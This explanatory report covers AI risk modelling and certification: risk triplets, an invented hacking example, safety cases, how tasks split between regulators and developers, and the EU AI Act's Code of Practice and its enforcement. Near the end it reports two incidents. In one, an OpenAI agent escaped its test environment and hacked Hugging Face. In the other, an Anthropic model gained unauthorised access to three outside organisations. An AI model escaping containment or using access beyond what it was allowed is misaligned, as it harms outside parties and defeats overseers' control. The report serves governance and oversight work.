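# Who should model the risks of AI: regulators, developers and international bodies in AI certification

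## What is an AI risk model, and how could a certificate rest on one?

An AI risk model is a structured estimate of the harm that an AI system could cause. It lays out the chains of events that lead from a source of danger, such as a program's skill at breaking into computers, to injury or loss, with a likelihood and severity for each chain. Nuclear engineers have built models of this kind since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a US government project that estimated the odds of a catastrophic reactor accident. The practice is new for AI, and most of the detailed work dates from 2025 and 2026 and deals with "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

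A regulator that certifies an AI system as safe enough to release needs a basis for that finding, and one option is to compare an estimate of harm with a limit fixed beforehand. A developer making the estimate would know its own system far better than any outsider, but would also stand to gain from a low number. A regulator would have no product to sell, but would usually have less expertise. Because AI systems cross borders, every country also has some reason to care how others make their estimates.

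### Scenarios and numbers

The usual starting point is a paper by two American risk consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answers fill a table with one line per scenario. In symbols, the risk is the whole set of lines,

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)},

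where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguished risk from hazard. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than in a liner. They also disliked the formula "probability times consequence", which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* still lists as a common definition in engineering. Multiplying the two can give a rare disaster the same score as a frequent nuisance, and they wanted decision-makers to see the difference.

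*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to AI. It defines risk modelling as scenario building combined with risk estimation. Scenario building traces the causal steps from hazard to harm. An analyst may work backwards from the disaster to the combinations of failures that would produce it (a fault tree), or forwards from a first event along each branch (an event tree). Risk estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity to these steps. Without scenarios, analysts tend to estimate whatever is easy to measure. Decision-makers also need the estimates to weigh scenarios against each other.

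*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two international standards that define "risk" differently. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm. ISO 31000, written for organisations in general, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes gains as well as losses. A company could follow ISO 31000 while attending mainly to threats to its own plans, so a certificate meant to protect the public needs the Guide 51 definition.

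### An invented example

Suppose a developer wants to release an AI system that is good at finding software flaws. The risk model has a single scenario, in which criminal groups use the system to attack companies. Each group that attacks does so once a year. The figures below are invented.

| Input | Invented value | Where a real model would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Capable criminal groups | 200 | Threat intelligence: part count, part judgment |
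| Share that attack in a year | 30% | Incident records, which miss unreported attacks |
| Success rate without the AI system | 4% | Past cases and expert review |
| Success rate with the AI system | 10% | Expert judgment, informed by test scores |
| Damage per success | $50 million | Loss reports, which vary widely |

Thirty per cent of the 200 groups attack each year, which gives 60 attacks. Without the AI system, 4% of the attacks succeed, so there are 2.4 successful attacks a year and an expected loss of $120 million. With it, 10% succeed, which raises those figures to 6 and $300 million. The system therefore adds 3.6 successful attacks and $180 million of expected loss a year.

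Four of the five inputs are based at least partly on records. The 10% is not, because the system is not yet on the market and no criminal has used it. Evaluators can measure the system's score on a test beforehand, but experts have to turn that score into a success rate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this. Analysts first estimate the risk with little or no AI. They then ask a panel of experts how each input would change if attackers had a system with a given test score, and the experts give a most likely value and a range. A computer draws values from those ranges many times to produce a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

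Real models of this form exist. The same group built nine of them for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), each with the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage as inputs. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the level without AI. The group advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. Its models also let AI change all four inputs, which the invented example does not. If easier attacks led 45% of the groups in that example to attack instead of 30%, the added loss would come to $330 million.

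The average also doesn't show how likely a very bad year is. If the 60 attacks succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance of ten or more successes in one year, and so of a loss of at least $500 million, rises from about 1 in 8,000 without the system to about 1 in 14 with it. That is an increase of several hundred times, while expected loss rises only by a factor of two and a half. Kaplan and Garrick refused to represent risk with a single number for this sort of reason.

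Independence is itself a strong assumption. Suppose an attack has two steps, and an attacker using the AI system has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The attack succeeds a quarter of the time if the steps are independent, but half the time if the same skill decides both. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a survey based on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note that most current models assume independence but seldom have grounds to, since a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) respond to the general shortage of data by placing likelihood and severity in bands, each roughly an order of magnitude wide, instead of giving exact figures.

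The example also leaves out some scenarios, including attacks by states and attacks that the system carries out on its own. Critics made the same complaint about the Reactor Safety Study, arguing that the true list of scenarios is infinite, so any written list is incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and added a line to the table for all the scenarios nobody had thought of, with its own probability. One piece of evidence for that probability is that no such event has happened so far. This evidence is stronger for a reactor design with decades of operation than for an AI system released last month. Workshop participants told Jackson and colleagues that many present methods may amount to lower bounds on risk. This is a serious limitation for a certificate, because a lower bound can show that a system's risk exceeds a limit but not that it stays below one.

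### Capability evaluations and safety cases

Most AI developers already publish something that looks like a risk assessment, usually based on capability evaluations. These test what a system can do, for example how many of a set of hacking exercises it solves. According to Murray and colleagues, the leading companies set capability thresholds, attach safeguards to each threshold, and test whether a new model has crossed any of them. Touzet and colleagues object that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. In the invented example, the score helps to fill one cell of the table, but it doesn't measure how many criminal groups exist or how much a break-in costs. Two systems with the same score also carry different risks if one is open to everybody and the other only to screened customers.

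*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most company frameworks use already available AI as the baseline for a new model, and warns that this can make a growing danger look like acceptable progress. In the example, if an earlier system had already raised the success rate to 9%, a new one at 10% would add only 0.6 successes and $30 million. Each release in a series like this could pass while the total kept rising.

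A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts from the claim of safety, breaks it into smaller claims and looks for enough evidence to support each, whereas a risk modeller starts from the hazard and tries to follow every important path to harm. Touzet and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to overlook evidence that it is not. They want risk models to support claims in safety cases, such as "we have identified and estimated the main hazards", but do not accept a safety case as a replacement for one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also puts risk assessment first, because a developer needs it to understand the threats before arguing that the system is safe.

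### Probabilistic and deterministic analysis

The invented example is a probabilistic analysis because it estimates how often things go wrong and how badly. Safety engineers also use deterministic analysis, which leaves probability out. Suppose a pipe carrying cooling water into a nuclear reactor breaks. The operator must show that the emergency cooling would still prevent damage to the core, even if the worst single failure of a safety system happened at the same moment. The result is a pass or a fail. A probabilistic analysis of the same reactor examines thousands of accident sequences, using realistic rather than pessimistic assumptions, and produces a figure such as the yearly probability of a core meltdown.

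Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines and found both kinds of analysis in each. The submarine case challenges the idea of basing a certificate on probabilities. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme certifies that a hull will stay watertight and that the boat can recover from flooding. It accepts only evidence that somebody can verify by observation, measurement or test, which rules out probabilistic assessments.

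For AI, Touzet and colleagues want a mixture of deterministic and probabilistic methods, with deterministic proof for harms so severe that they think the probability must be zero. That standard is hard to meet. Kaplan and Garrick held that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero, and the cooling test supports this, since a reactor that passes has survived only one kind of break and one further failure. Proof is also hard for advanced AI because a model's inner workings come from training rather than piece-by-piece design, so engineers have neither separate components to test nor a short, stable list of worst cases. Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI systems that engineers could prove safe. Until such systems exist, a certificate for advanced AI would have to rely mostly on probabilities.

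### What a certificate is

Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, define certification as attestation that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. The international standard ISO/IEC 17000, whose definition is reproduced on Gaia-X's *Certification* page, limits the term to attestation by a third party. For advanced AI, the useful meaning is a formal finding by an authorised body. Such a finding does not automatically grant permission. According to Gaia-X's *Attestation* page, which uses the same ISO/IEC vocabulary, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

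A licence is legal permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. An audit examines evidence against stated criteria and produces findings, though someone else may decide how to act on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for instance, uses the term for outside assessment of AI companies' safety and security practices. A standard sets requirements precise enough for an outsider to check whether a company has met them, while a guideline recommends a way of working but allows departures from it. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

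What a certificate means and how long it lasts depend on what is certified. A certificate for an AI model would record that the estimated risk of one system is below a limit, and it would go out of date with the next version. A certificate for a company would record that the company builds and maintains its risk models competently, and it could outlast any single product. Cihon and colleagues lean towards this second approach for AI in general, recommending governance criteria that keep their value as the technology rapidly changes. An international body could also certify a country's regulator, which would give other countries grounds to accept that regulator's certificates. ISO uses a separate term, accreditation, for attesting that an assessing body is competent.

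According to Cihon and colleagues, a certificate can fail because its holder does not meet the criteria or because the criteria do not serve their purpose. A certificate based on a risk model can fail in either way. The developer may have distorted the model's inputs, or may have carefully modelled criminal hackers when the real danger came from another source.

### The proposal

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, sketch an arrangement that combines these parts. National regulators require developers to model the risks of their systems. Developers build the models, following international guidelines, and independent experts audit the result. The regulator then compares the estimated risk with a limit set in advance and decides whether the developer may deploy the system, so the certificate works as a licence. Touzet and colleagues present this design,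 which draws on an earlier framework by Campos and colleagues (2025), as one coherent option among several.

If the regulator in the invented example allows no more than $100 million of added expected loss a year, the system fails at $180 million. But if the developer's experts put the success rate with AI at 7% instead of 10%, the number of successful attacks falls from 6 to 4.2, the added loss falls to $90 million, and the system passes. The lower figure might reflect better safeguards or a more optimistic panel. The decision depends on the one input that nobody could measure, and under this arrangement the developer supplies it. The proposal therefore needs the auditors, and the guidelines would have to cover how developers choose and question their experts.

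The authors leave the institutional choices to policymakers and to public debate. They list these questions as open:

- Should risk modelling be mandatory, and who should mandate it?
- Must developers follow particular guidelines or standards, and who sets them?
- Does AI need a counterpart to the International Civil Aviation Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency?
- Who should do the modelling, and who should audit it?
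- Should the results be public?
- How much risk is tolerable, and how should society set the level?
- What mixture of deterministic and probabilistic requirements suits AI?
- Should the results go to a regulator for comparison with a limit, or into a safety case that the developer writes?

Requiring a safety case shifts responsibility more than the wording suggests. The developer proposes what counts as safe enough and the regulator has to find any flaws in the argument, whereas a limit requires the regulator to say beforehand how much harm is too much.

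## How can the work be divided between regulators, companies and international bodies?

Certifying an AI system on the strength of a risk model involves eight tasks, and different people can do each of them:

1. Ordering that somebody make a risk model at all.
2. Setting the method, such as which scenarios to include and how to question experts.
3. Building the model.
4. Checking it.
5. Setting the limit that the estimate must stay under.
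6. Deciding whether the developer may release the system.
7. Publishing the results.
8. Overseeing the regulator, so that it does its own share competently and does not come to serve the industry.

In the invented hacking example, a developer that builds the risk model can get its system passed by estimating the attackers' success rate at 7% instead of 10%. If it also chose the method, it could compare the system with a recent AI system instead of with no AI. If it set the limit too, it could raise that from $100 million to $200 million. None of these changes would make the system safer, so it matters how many of the tasks one party does.

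No single party has all the information needed to model AI risks. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers know how they built and tested a system, while the organisations that use it know how it behaves in practice, if anyone records this. Governments have intelligence about hostile groups that companies lack. Governments and companies therefore each have secrets to protect from the other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how developers can run sensitive tests without leaking classified data, and mentions guaranteed deletion and testing on government hardware as possible answers.

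### Six arrangements

The table gives a simplified version of each arrangement. Real laws mix them.

| Task | Voluntary self-assessment | Developer models under national mandate | Developer's safety case | Regulator models | Licensed verifiers | International body assesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order a model | Developer | National law | National law (requires a safety case) | National law | National or state law | Treaty |
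| Set the method | Developer | International body drafts guidelines, regulator adopts them | Developer | Regulator | Verifier, subject to the licensing body | International body |
| Build the model | Developer | Developer | Developer | Regulator | Developer | International body |
| Check it | Developer's staff or contractors | Independent auditors | Regulator | Outside experts | Verifier | Experts from member states |
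| Set the limit | Developer | Regulator | Developer proposes, regulator judges | Regulator | Government | Member states |
| Decide on release | Developer | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator, or developer if the finding is advisory | National regulators, using the body's finding |
| Publish results | Developer, if it wishes | Developer and regulator | Developer and regulator | Regulator | Verifier, in part | International body, in part |
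| Oversee the regulator | No regulator to oversee | Courts and legislature | Courts and legislature | Courts and legislature | Courts and legislature, which also watch the licensing body | Member states |

**Voluntary self-assessment** keeps the work inside the company, which already has most of the information and many of the specialists. The company also doesn't have to share its secrets. Self-assessment has more legal force than it seems, at least in the United States. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, not just by what was common. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat at fault for lacking a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one. A developer that ignored a well-known voluntary standard might be found negligent in the same way.

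But a court of this kind acts after the harm, and some harms could exceed what any company can pay. Until the court acts, the company estimates the risk, arranges the checks and sets the limit, even though it gains from a low estimate. Outsiders may have no part in this process. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 0% for third-party validation of risk models because the framework did not mention outside input into the modelling.

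Touzet and colleagues sketch a system of **developer modelling under a national mandate**, with international guidelines. Developers would model the risks because they know the system, but they would not set the limit or decide much of the method. Common guidelines would also let one country's regulator understand a model built for another's. Kierans and colleagues suggest a softer version for the United States, in which a federal body certifies developers and those who take part are rewarded with a cap on liability. Such a cap limits what a company pays but not how much harm it can do, as they concede of the nuclear industry's cap.

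The weak point is staffing. A regulator that cannot tell a careful 7% from a convenient one is comparing the limit with whatever number the developer sends. Auditors help, but somebody in government has to judge the auditors. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from an international organisation based in China, assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for controlling deployment. Thirteen of the 24 are high-income countries, so the world as a whole is probably less ready than that. (The assessment used public information, and would miss any expertise that governments keep quiet about.)

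**A developer's safety case** suits a technology that changes faster than the rules, because the regulator doesn't have to foresee every danger or prescribe a method. However, the developer selects the evidence, and finding what it left out takes at least as much expertise as checking a risk model built to a common method. Two companies may also argue their cases so differently that nobody can tell which system is riskier.

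**Modelling by the regulator** removes the commercial motive for a low risk estimate. A government team could use classified intelligence on attackers and ask the same experts the same questions about every developer, making the results comparable. But it would still depend on the companies for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers currently decide who may examine their models and in what form. A law could require them to grant access, but the regulator would then need enough specialists to do the modelling as well as supervise it, and it would be judging its own work. Developers can also change a design most cheaply before the main training run, so a government risk model finished just before release would come too late to inform those changes.

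**Licensed verifiers**, which US legislation calls independent verification organizations, are one way around the shortage of government staff. A private body can specialise, and the state can make access to developers' secrets a condition of the scheme. Kalkar and colleagues propose that, before testing, the verifier list the information it needs, that an oversight body decide whether the request is proportionate, and that an arbitrator settle disputes. If the developer still withholds something, the verifier should be able to return a finding of "insufficient evidence", so that developers cannot pass by withholding information.

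Private verifiers may not be very independent. If developers choose and pay them, a strict verifier loses business. Even with separate funding, few people are qualified, and many of them work for the companies being examined, so both sides may share blind spots about which risks matter. Verifiers also cannot take over the whole job. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to decide which risks call for intervention. Verifiers are therefore best seen as a way of doing the checking, and a country could add them to any arrangement in which the developer builds the model.

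Their publication scheme would also work elsewhere. The company and the oversight body receive the full report, and a regulator or court can see it if the company has to correct something. A business that uses the system learns how it performs in that business, but not the developer's trade secrets. Standards bodies get anonymous results pooled from many assessments, and the public gets a short statement of what the verifier examined, the result and its limits. Risk models seem to need some division like this, because a detailed scenario for attacking a power grid would also be useful to attackers.

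**Direct assessment by an international body** is attractive because AI products cross borders. One team of scarce experts could serve many countries, and no government could attract developers by accepting lower estimates of risk. But the body would need access to systems with military and commercial value, and a state that hosts a leading developer has strong reasons to refuse that access. The World Internet Conference divides responsibility according to who controls a system, who has information about it and who can respond. It therefore has international organisations coordinate by aligning terms and standards, helping countries report incidents to one another and supporting those with less capacity. It suggests starting with joint evaluations and only gradually exploring mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's results.

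### Roles inside the developer

All but two of these arrangements leave the modelling to the developer, so the division of work within the company also matters. Touzet and colleagues take their design from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which deals mostly with this internal division.

The framework starts from a risk tolerance, the total level of risk that society will accept. Campos and colleagues hold that regulators should in principle set it through a democratic process. They cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours. Because AI has no such regulator, they ask developers to set and document a risk tolerance themselves for now, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

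The developer then uses risk models to turn the tolerance into pairs of thresholds, one for an AI model's dangerous capabilities and one for the protections against them. In a hypothetical example, once an AI model scores 60% on a set of hacking exercises, the developer must reach a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. If it cannot reach that level, it must stop development until it can.

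Within a company, a named senior manager "owns" each risk, and senior management decides whether to proceed under rules written beforehand. A chief risk officer runs the process and challenges those managers, but owns no risks and so has no decision of their own to defend. The board oversees management. Internal auditors report to the board's audit committee instead of to the managers they examine, and external auditors supply expertise that the internal ones lack. Independent third parties review the test procedures and run tests themselves. The company discloses its risks and governance structure, and reports incidents to an industry body or a regulator.

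In the invented example, a chief risk officer might ask why the panel had settled on 7%. Asking is a real safeguard and takes little effort, but the company that wants to release the system pays the officer's salary.

Touzet and colleagues attribute the regulator's comparison to the framework, but the earlier paper has no such step and leaves the decision on release to the developer's senior managers. Five of its six authors also worked on the later paper, so their thinking may have changed. Measured against the eight tasks, though, the original framework is a much stricter form of self-assessment, with a limit that a regulator would eventually set. The licence was added later, and the framework's detailed roles do not cover how a regulator would run it.

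### How four other industries do it

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, governments usually define the acceptable risk and companies must prove that they meet it. Every company of the same type within a country faces the same requirements, and inspectors come back after the first approval. They found an "inversion" of this practice in AI, where developers defined acceptable risk for themselves and governments could test a system only if its developer agreed. This was the situation in October 2024, when nine companies that had joined a set of international safety commitments had yet to publish a policy for frontier AI. Some laws have since begun to change it.

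Regulators define acceptable risk in a wide range of ways. According to Behrens and Özcan, the US nuclear regulator uses numerical limits, while its British counterpart asks operators to reduce risk as far as is practicable and judges each site's safety case separately. Medicines regulators in Denmark and Japan weigh each drug's benefits against its harms. Australia's aviation authority relies more on individual safety cases than the American and European authorities do, which makes it easier to accommodate new technologies such as drones. These examples support having government decide what risk is acceptable and placing the burden of proof on the company. They give much less support to a single number fixed in advance, and they are as consistent with a safety-case regime as with the proposal by Touzet and colleagues.

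The role of international bodies is also somewhat unclear, because two accounts of it differ. A companion brief for policymakers, the International Center for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds*, says that these industries define their thresholds internationally and that countries then adopt them. The longer study says that, at least for nuclear power, many international standards are not binding and national authorities work out the specific thresholds. The study's account is more convincing, since it also reports that France's threshold for reactor failure is stricter than America's.

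Four sectors are limited evidence for a general rule, especially because Behrens and Özcan picked industries that can cause serious public harm and already have well-developed systems for assessing risk. This sample can show what such systems have in common, but not whether the common features made the industries safe, because it includes no dangerous industry that divided the work differently. The national examples also come from rich countries with capable regulators. Behrens and Özcan mention that the rule was in force in aviation when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, after the manufacturer had kept important information from the regulator.

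The pattern is less consistent when more industries are included. In the survey by Touzet and colleagues, banks state their own "risk appetite", the chance of loss they will accept, and regulators add compulsory stress tests. In the US Navy's submarine programme, the state certifies its own boats. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) draws on nine high-risk regimes, but it addresses who should audit rather than who should set the limit.

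There is a case for letting governments set the limit whatever other industries do. A developer may well know best how likely its system is to cause harm, but that gives it no special authority to decide how much harm other people should accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises discussions at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, where participants acknowledged that any answer to "how safe is safe enough?" contains value judgements, and wanted the public and civil society involved along with governments and developers.

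## What do AI laws already require developers to model?

The European Union has come closest to making risk modelling a legal duty. Its AI Act, in force since 2024, requires developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to assess and reduce the large-scale harm that misuse or failure of these models could cause. The category covers the most capable models, and most of their leading developers have signed a code that explicitly commits them to risk modelling. But none of these developers needs a certificate, licence or any other approval before releasing a model in Europe.

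### The duty in Article 55

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety rules thought this presumption would become too broad. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the rules for about 5 to 15 companies and warn that the presumption may cover hundreds of models within a few years.

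Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises the duties in Article 55. Developers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Article 55 does not mention risk models. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, much as the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 does, so an assessment that ignored either would be hard to defend. But the Act leaves the method open, and a developer could read Article 55 as requiring little more than a set of tests and a written judgement.

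The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, closes part of that gap. It is voluntary, and its safety chapter describes one way to comply with Article 55.

### What the Code asks a developer to do

Before releasing a model, a signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

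Some risks are always on the list. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission expects developers of the most advanced models to address cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. For each risk it identifies, the signatory writes "appropriate" scenarios. The Code lets the company decide how many to write and how detailed to make them, so it is unclear whether the invented hacking model, with its single scenario about criminal groups, would be enough.

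Measure 3.3 requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" and build on their scenarios. This wording usefully makes the duty stricter as methods improve, without anybody having to amend the Code. However, the duty is only as strict as the field's methods allow, and the Code does not name one that every company must follow. Two developers could therefore model the same danger in different ways and both claim to be at the state of the art.

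Under Measure 3.4, signatories then "estimate the probability and severity of harm". The estimate may be quantitative, qualitative or something in between. A company could report the hacking example as 3.6 extra successful attacks and $180 million of added loss a year, or as "moderate". Only the numerical estimate lets a regulator compare the system with a numerical limit or with another company's product.

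Developers set the limit themselves. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to set measurable "systemic risk tiers", including at least one that the model has not reached. The tiers must be "defined in terms of model capabilities", and they may also use risk estimates. A developer could therefore set a tier at solving 60% of a set of hacking exercises, the practice that Touzet and colleagues criticise. The developer must take its risk analysis into account when it applies the tiers, and justify why staying within them keeps the risk acceptable. But it could still build a careful risk model and then decide mostly on a test score.

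The same measure requires a safety margin for what the assessment may have missed, such as abilities the tests did not reveal or safeguards that users learn to get around. In the hacking example, the system passed because the optimistic panel's estimate of $90 million was under the limit of $100 million. A margin of 20% would lower the effective limit to $80 million, and the system would fail. The margin helps protect against estimates that suit the company, but the Code requires only that it be "appropriate" and leaves the company to decide what that means.

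Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with development, release or use only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

### The Model Report

The signatory sets out its reasoning in a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties. The report must contain "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It also includes the results of the risk modelling, the estimates, the main assumptions and uncertainties, and all relevant test results. For each relevant test, the signatory supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs so that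 officials can judge the scores themselves.

This is a safety case in all but name, and the timing makes it harder for the regulator to find any flaws.

| What the AI Office receives | When |
|---|---|
| The company's safety framework, including its acceptance criteria | Within five business days of the company confirming it, which must happen at least two weeks before release |
| The Model Report | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the company has sent an interim report and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith |
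| An updated Model Report | At least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions, and sooner if events undermine the justification |
| A first report on a serious incident | Between 2 and 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm |

The AI Office can read a company's criteria about a week before a release, but it may not see the full argument for the particular model until three weeks after it. The Code has no step at which the office approves the report. The public sees even less, because signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where necessary.

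### Who signed, and what happens to those who did not

The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta refused to sign in 2025. Meta is still missing from the list, as are the major Chinese developers.

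A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must show compliance by "other adequate means" and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects the company to explain why those measures are sufficient, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code. The company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, since the office will know less about how it works.

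This makes the Code more influential than its voluntary status suggests. Meta could try to satisfy Article 55 without a risk model, but it would probably have to explain what it had used instead. However, according to the Code's own objectives, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory gets a recognised way to make its case and closer cooperation with the regulator, but no document showing that its model complies.

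Developers have more time to make older models comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the deadline for models released before August 2025 is 2 August 2027.

### Why a recruitment tool can face a stricter procedure

The Act does require a formal assessment before release for another category, "high-risk AI systems", which are products with a sensitive use, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps control a medical device. Their providers must run a risk management process that estimates and evaluates foreseeable risks, meet requirements such as those on data quality and human oversight, and complete a "conformity assessment" to show that they have done so.

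The Act requires a conformity assessment for a recruitment tool but not for the powerful model underneath it. The difference is smaller in practice, because for most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list the provider carries out the assessment itself. Outside assessment applies mainly to some biometric systems and to products, such as many medical devices, that already needed it under other laws. It is done by "notified bodies", organisations designated by national governments, which are the Act's closest equivalent to licensed verifiers. They examine the evidence and can issue a certificate.

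None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over the developers of general-purpose models.

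### Enforcement since August 2026

Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties. The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Nevertheless, the Commission describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

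The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so the date of 29 August given in a law firm's note on Mondaq cannot be right.

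Early coverage also blurred which companies the Commission was asking about safety. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes requests to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright. According to the note on Mondaq and Nemko Digital's article, the 30 or more companies had to answer questions about copyright and training data, while the safety questions went to a selected group of leading developers whom the Commission has not named. If they are right, far fewer companies face questions about dangerous capabilities than the headline figure suggests.

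The reported safety questions cover protection against theft of the model by people or other AI systems, the access companies give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. None of them covers how a developer estimated its risks or why it found them acceptable. But Mätzler mentions additional questions on the Article 55 duties for providers of models with systemic risk, and these may well go further.

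Two incidents from the summer were a more direct test. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, describes requests to both companies after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these cases. Both incidents happened during testing, and the Code explicitly covers the period before release, but a company's promise under the Code cannot extend the Act's scope.

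The incidents also involved a system attacking on its own, a type of scenario that the invented example left out. Under the Code, a serious incident is a reason to update the Model Report if it undermines the developer's justification. The AI Office could therefore ask both companies whether they had modelled such an escape, and what probability they had given it. Comparing their answers with what happened would be a better check on a risk model than most regulators get.

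Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. A request does not imply a breach. Chloé Touzet, lead author of the proposal for risk-model certificates, had urged the Commission to act early. She told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

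It is doubtful that the office has enough staff for this. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which draws on the German news site Heise. That would make it less dependent on developers' test results, but someone would still have to estimate the attackers, victims and damage, because the tests would only show what a model can do.

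### Guidance on competitors and on responsibility inside the company

The AI Office has also begun to interpret the Code. On 17 July 2026 it met the signatories' taskforce, a forum on how to apply the rules, and discussed the "marginal-risk" clauses in some companies' frameworks. Under these clauses, if a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe system, a company may consider going further than it otherwise would, on the ground that its own model adds little to the danger.

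A regulator has reason to worry about this because, as in the hacking example, each release can seem only slightly more dangerous than the last while the total danger keeps rising. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. That narrows the exception, but a company would still be the first to judge whether its circumstances were exceptional.

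The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, deals with who does what inside a company. The Code divides the work into four responsibilities:

- oversight, normally by a committee of the board;
- ownership, by the executives whose research or products create the risk;
- support and monitoring, by an executive such as a chief risk officer who does not run those activities;
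- assurance, by internal auditors and, where appropriate, external ones.

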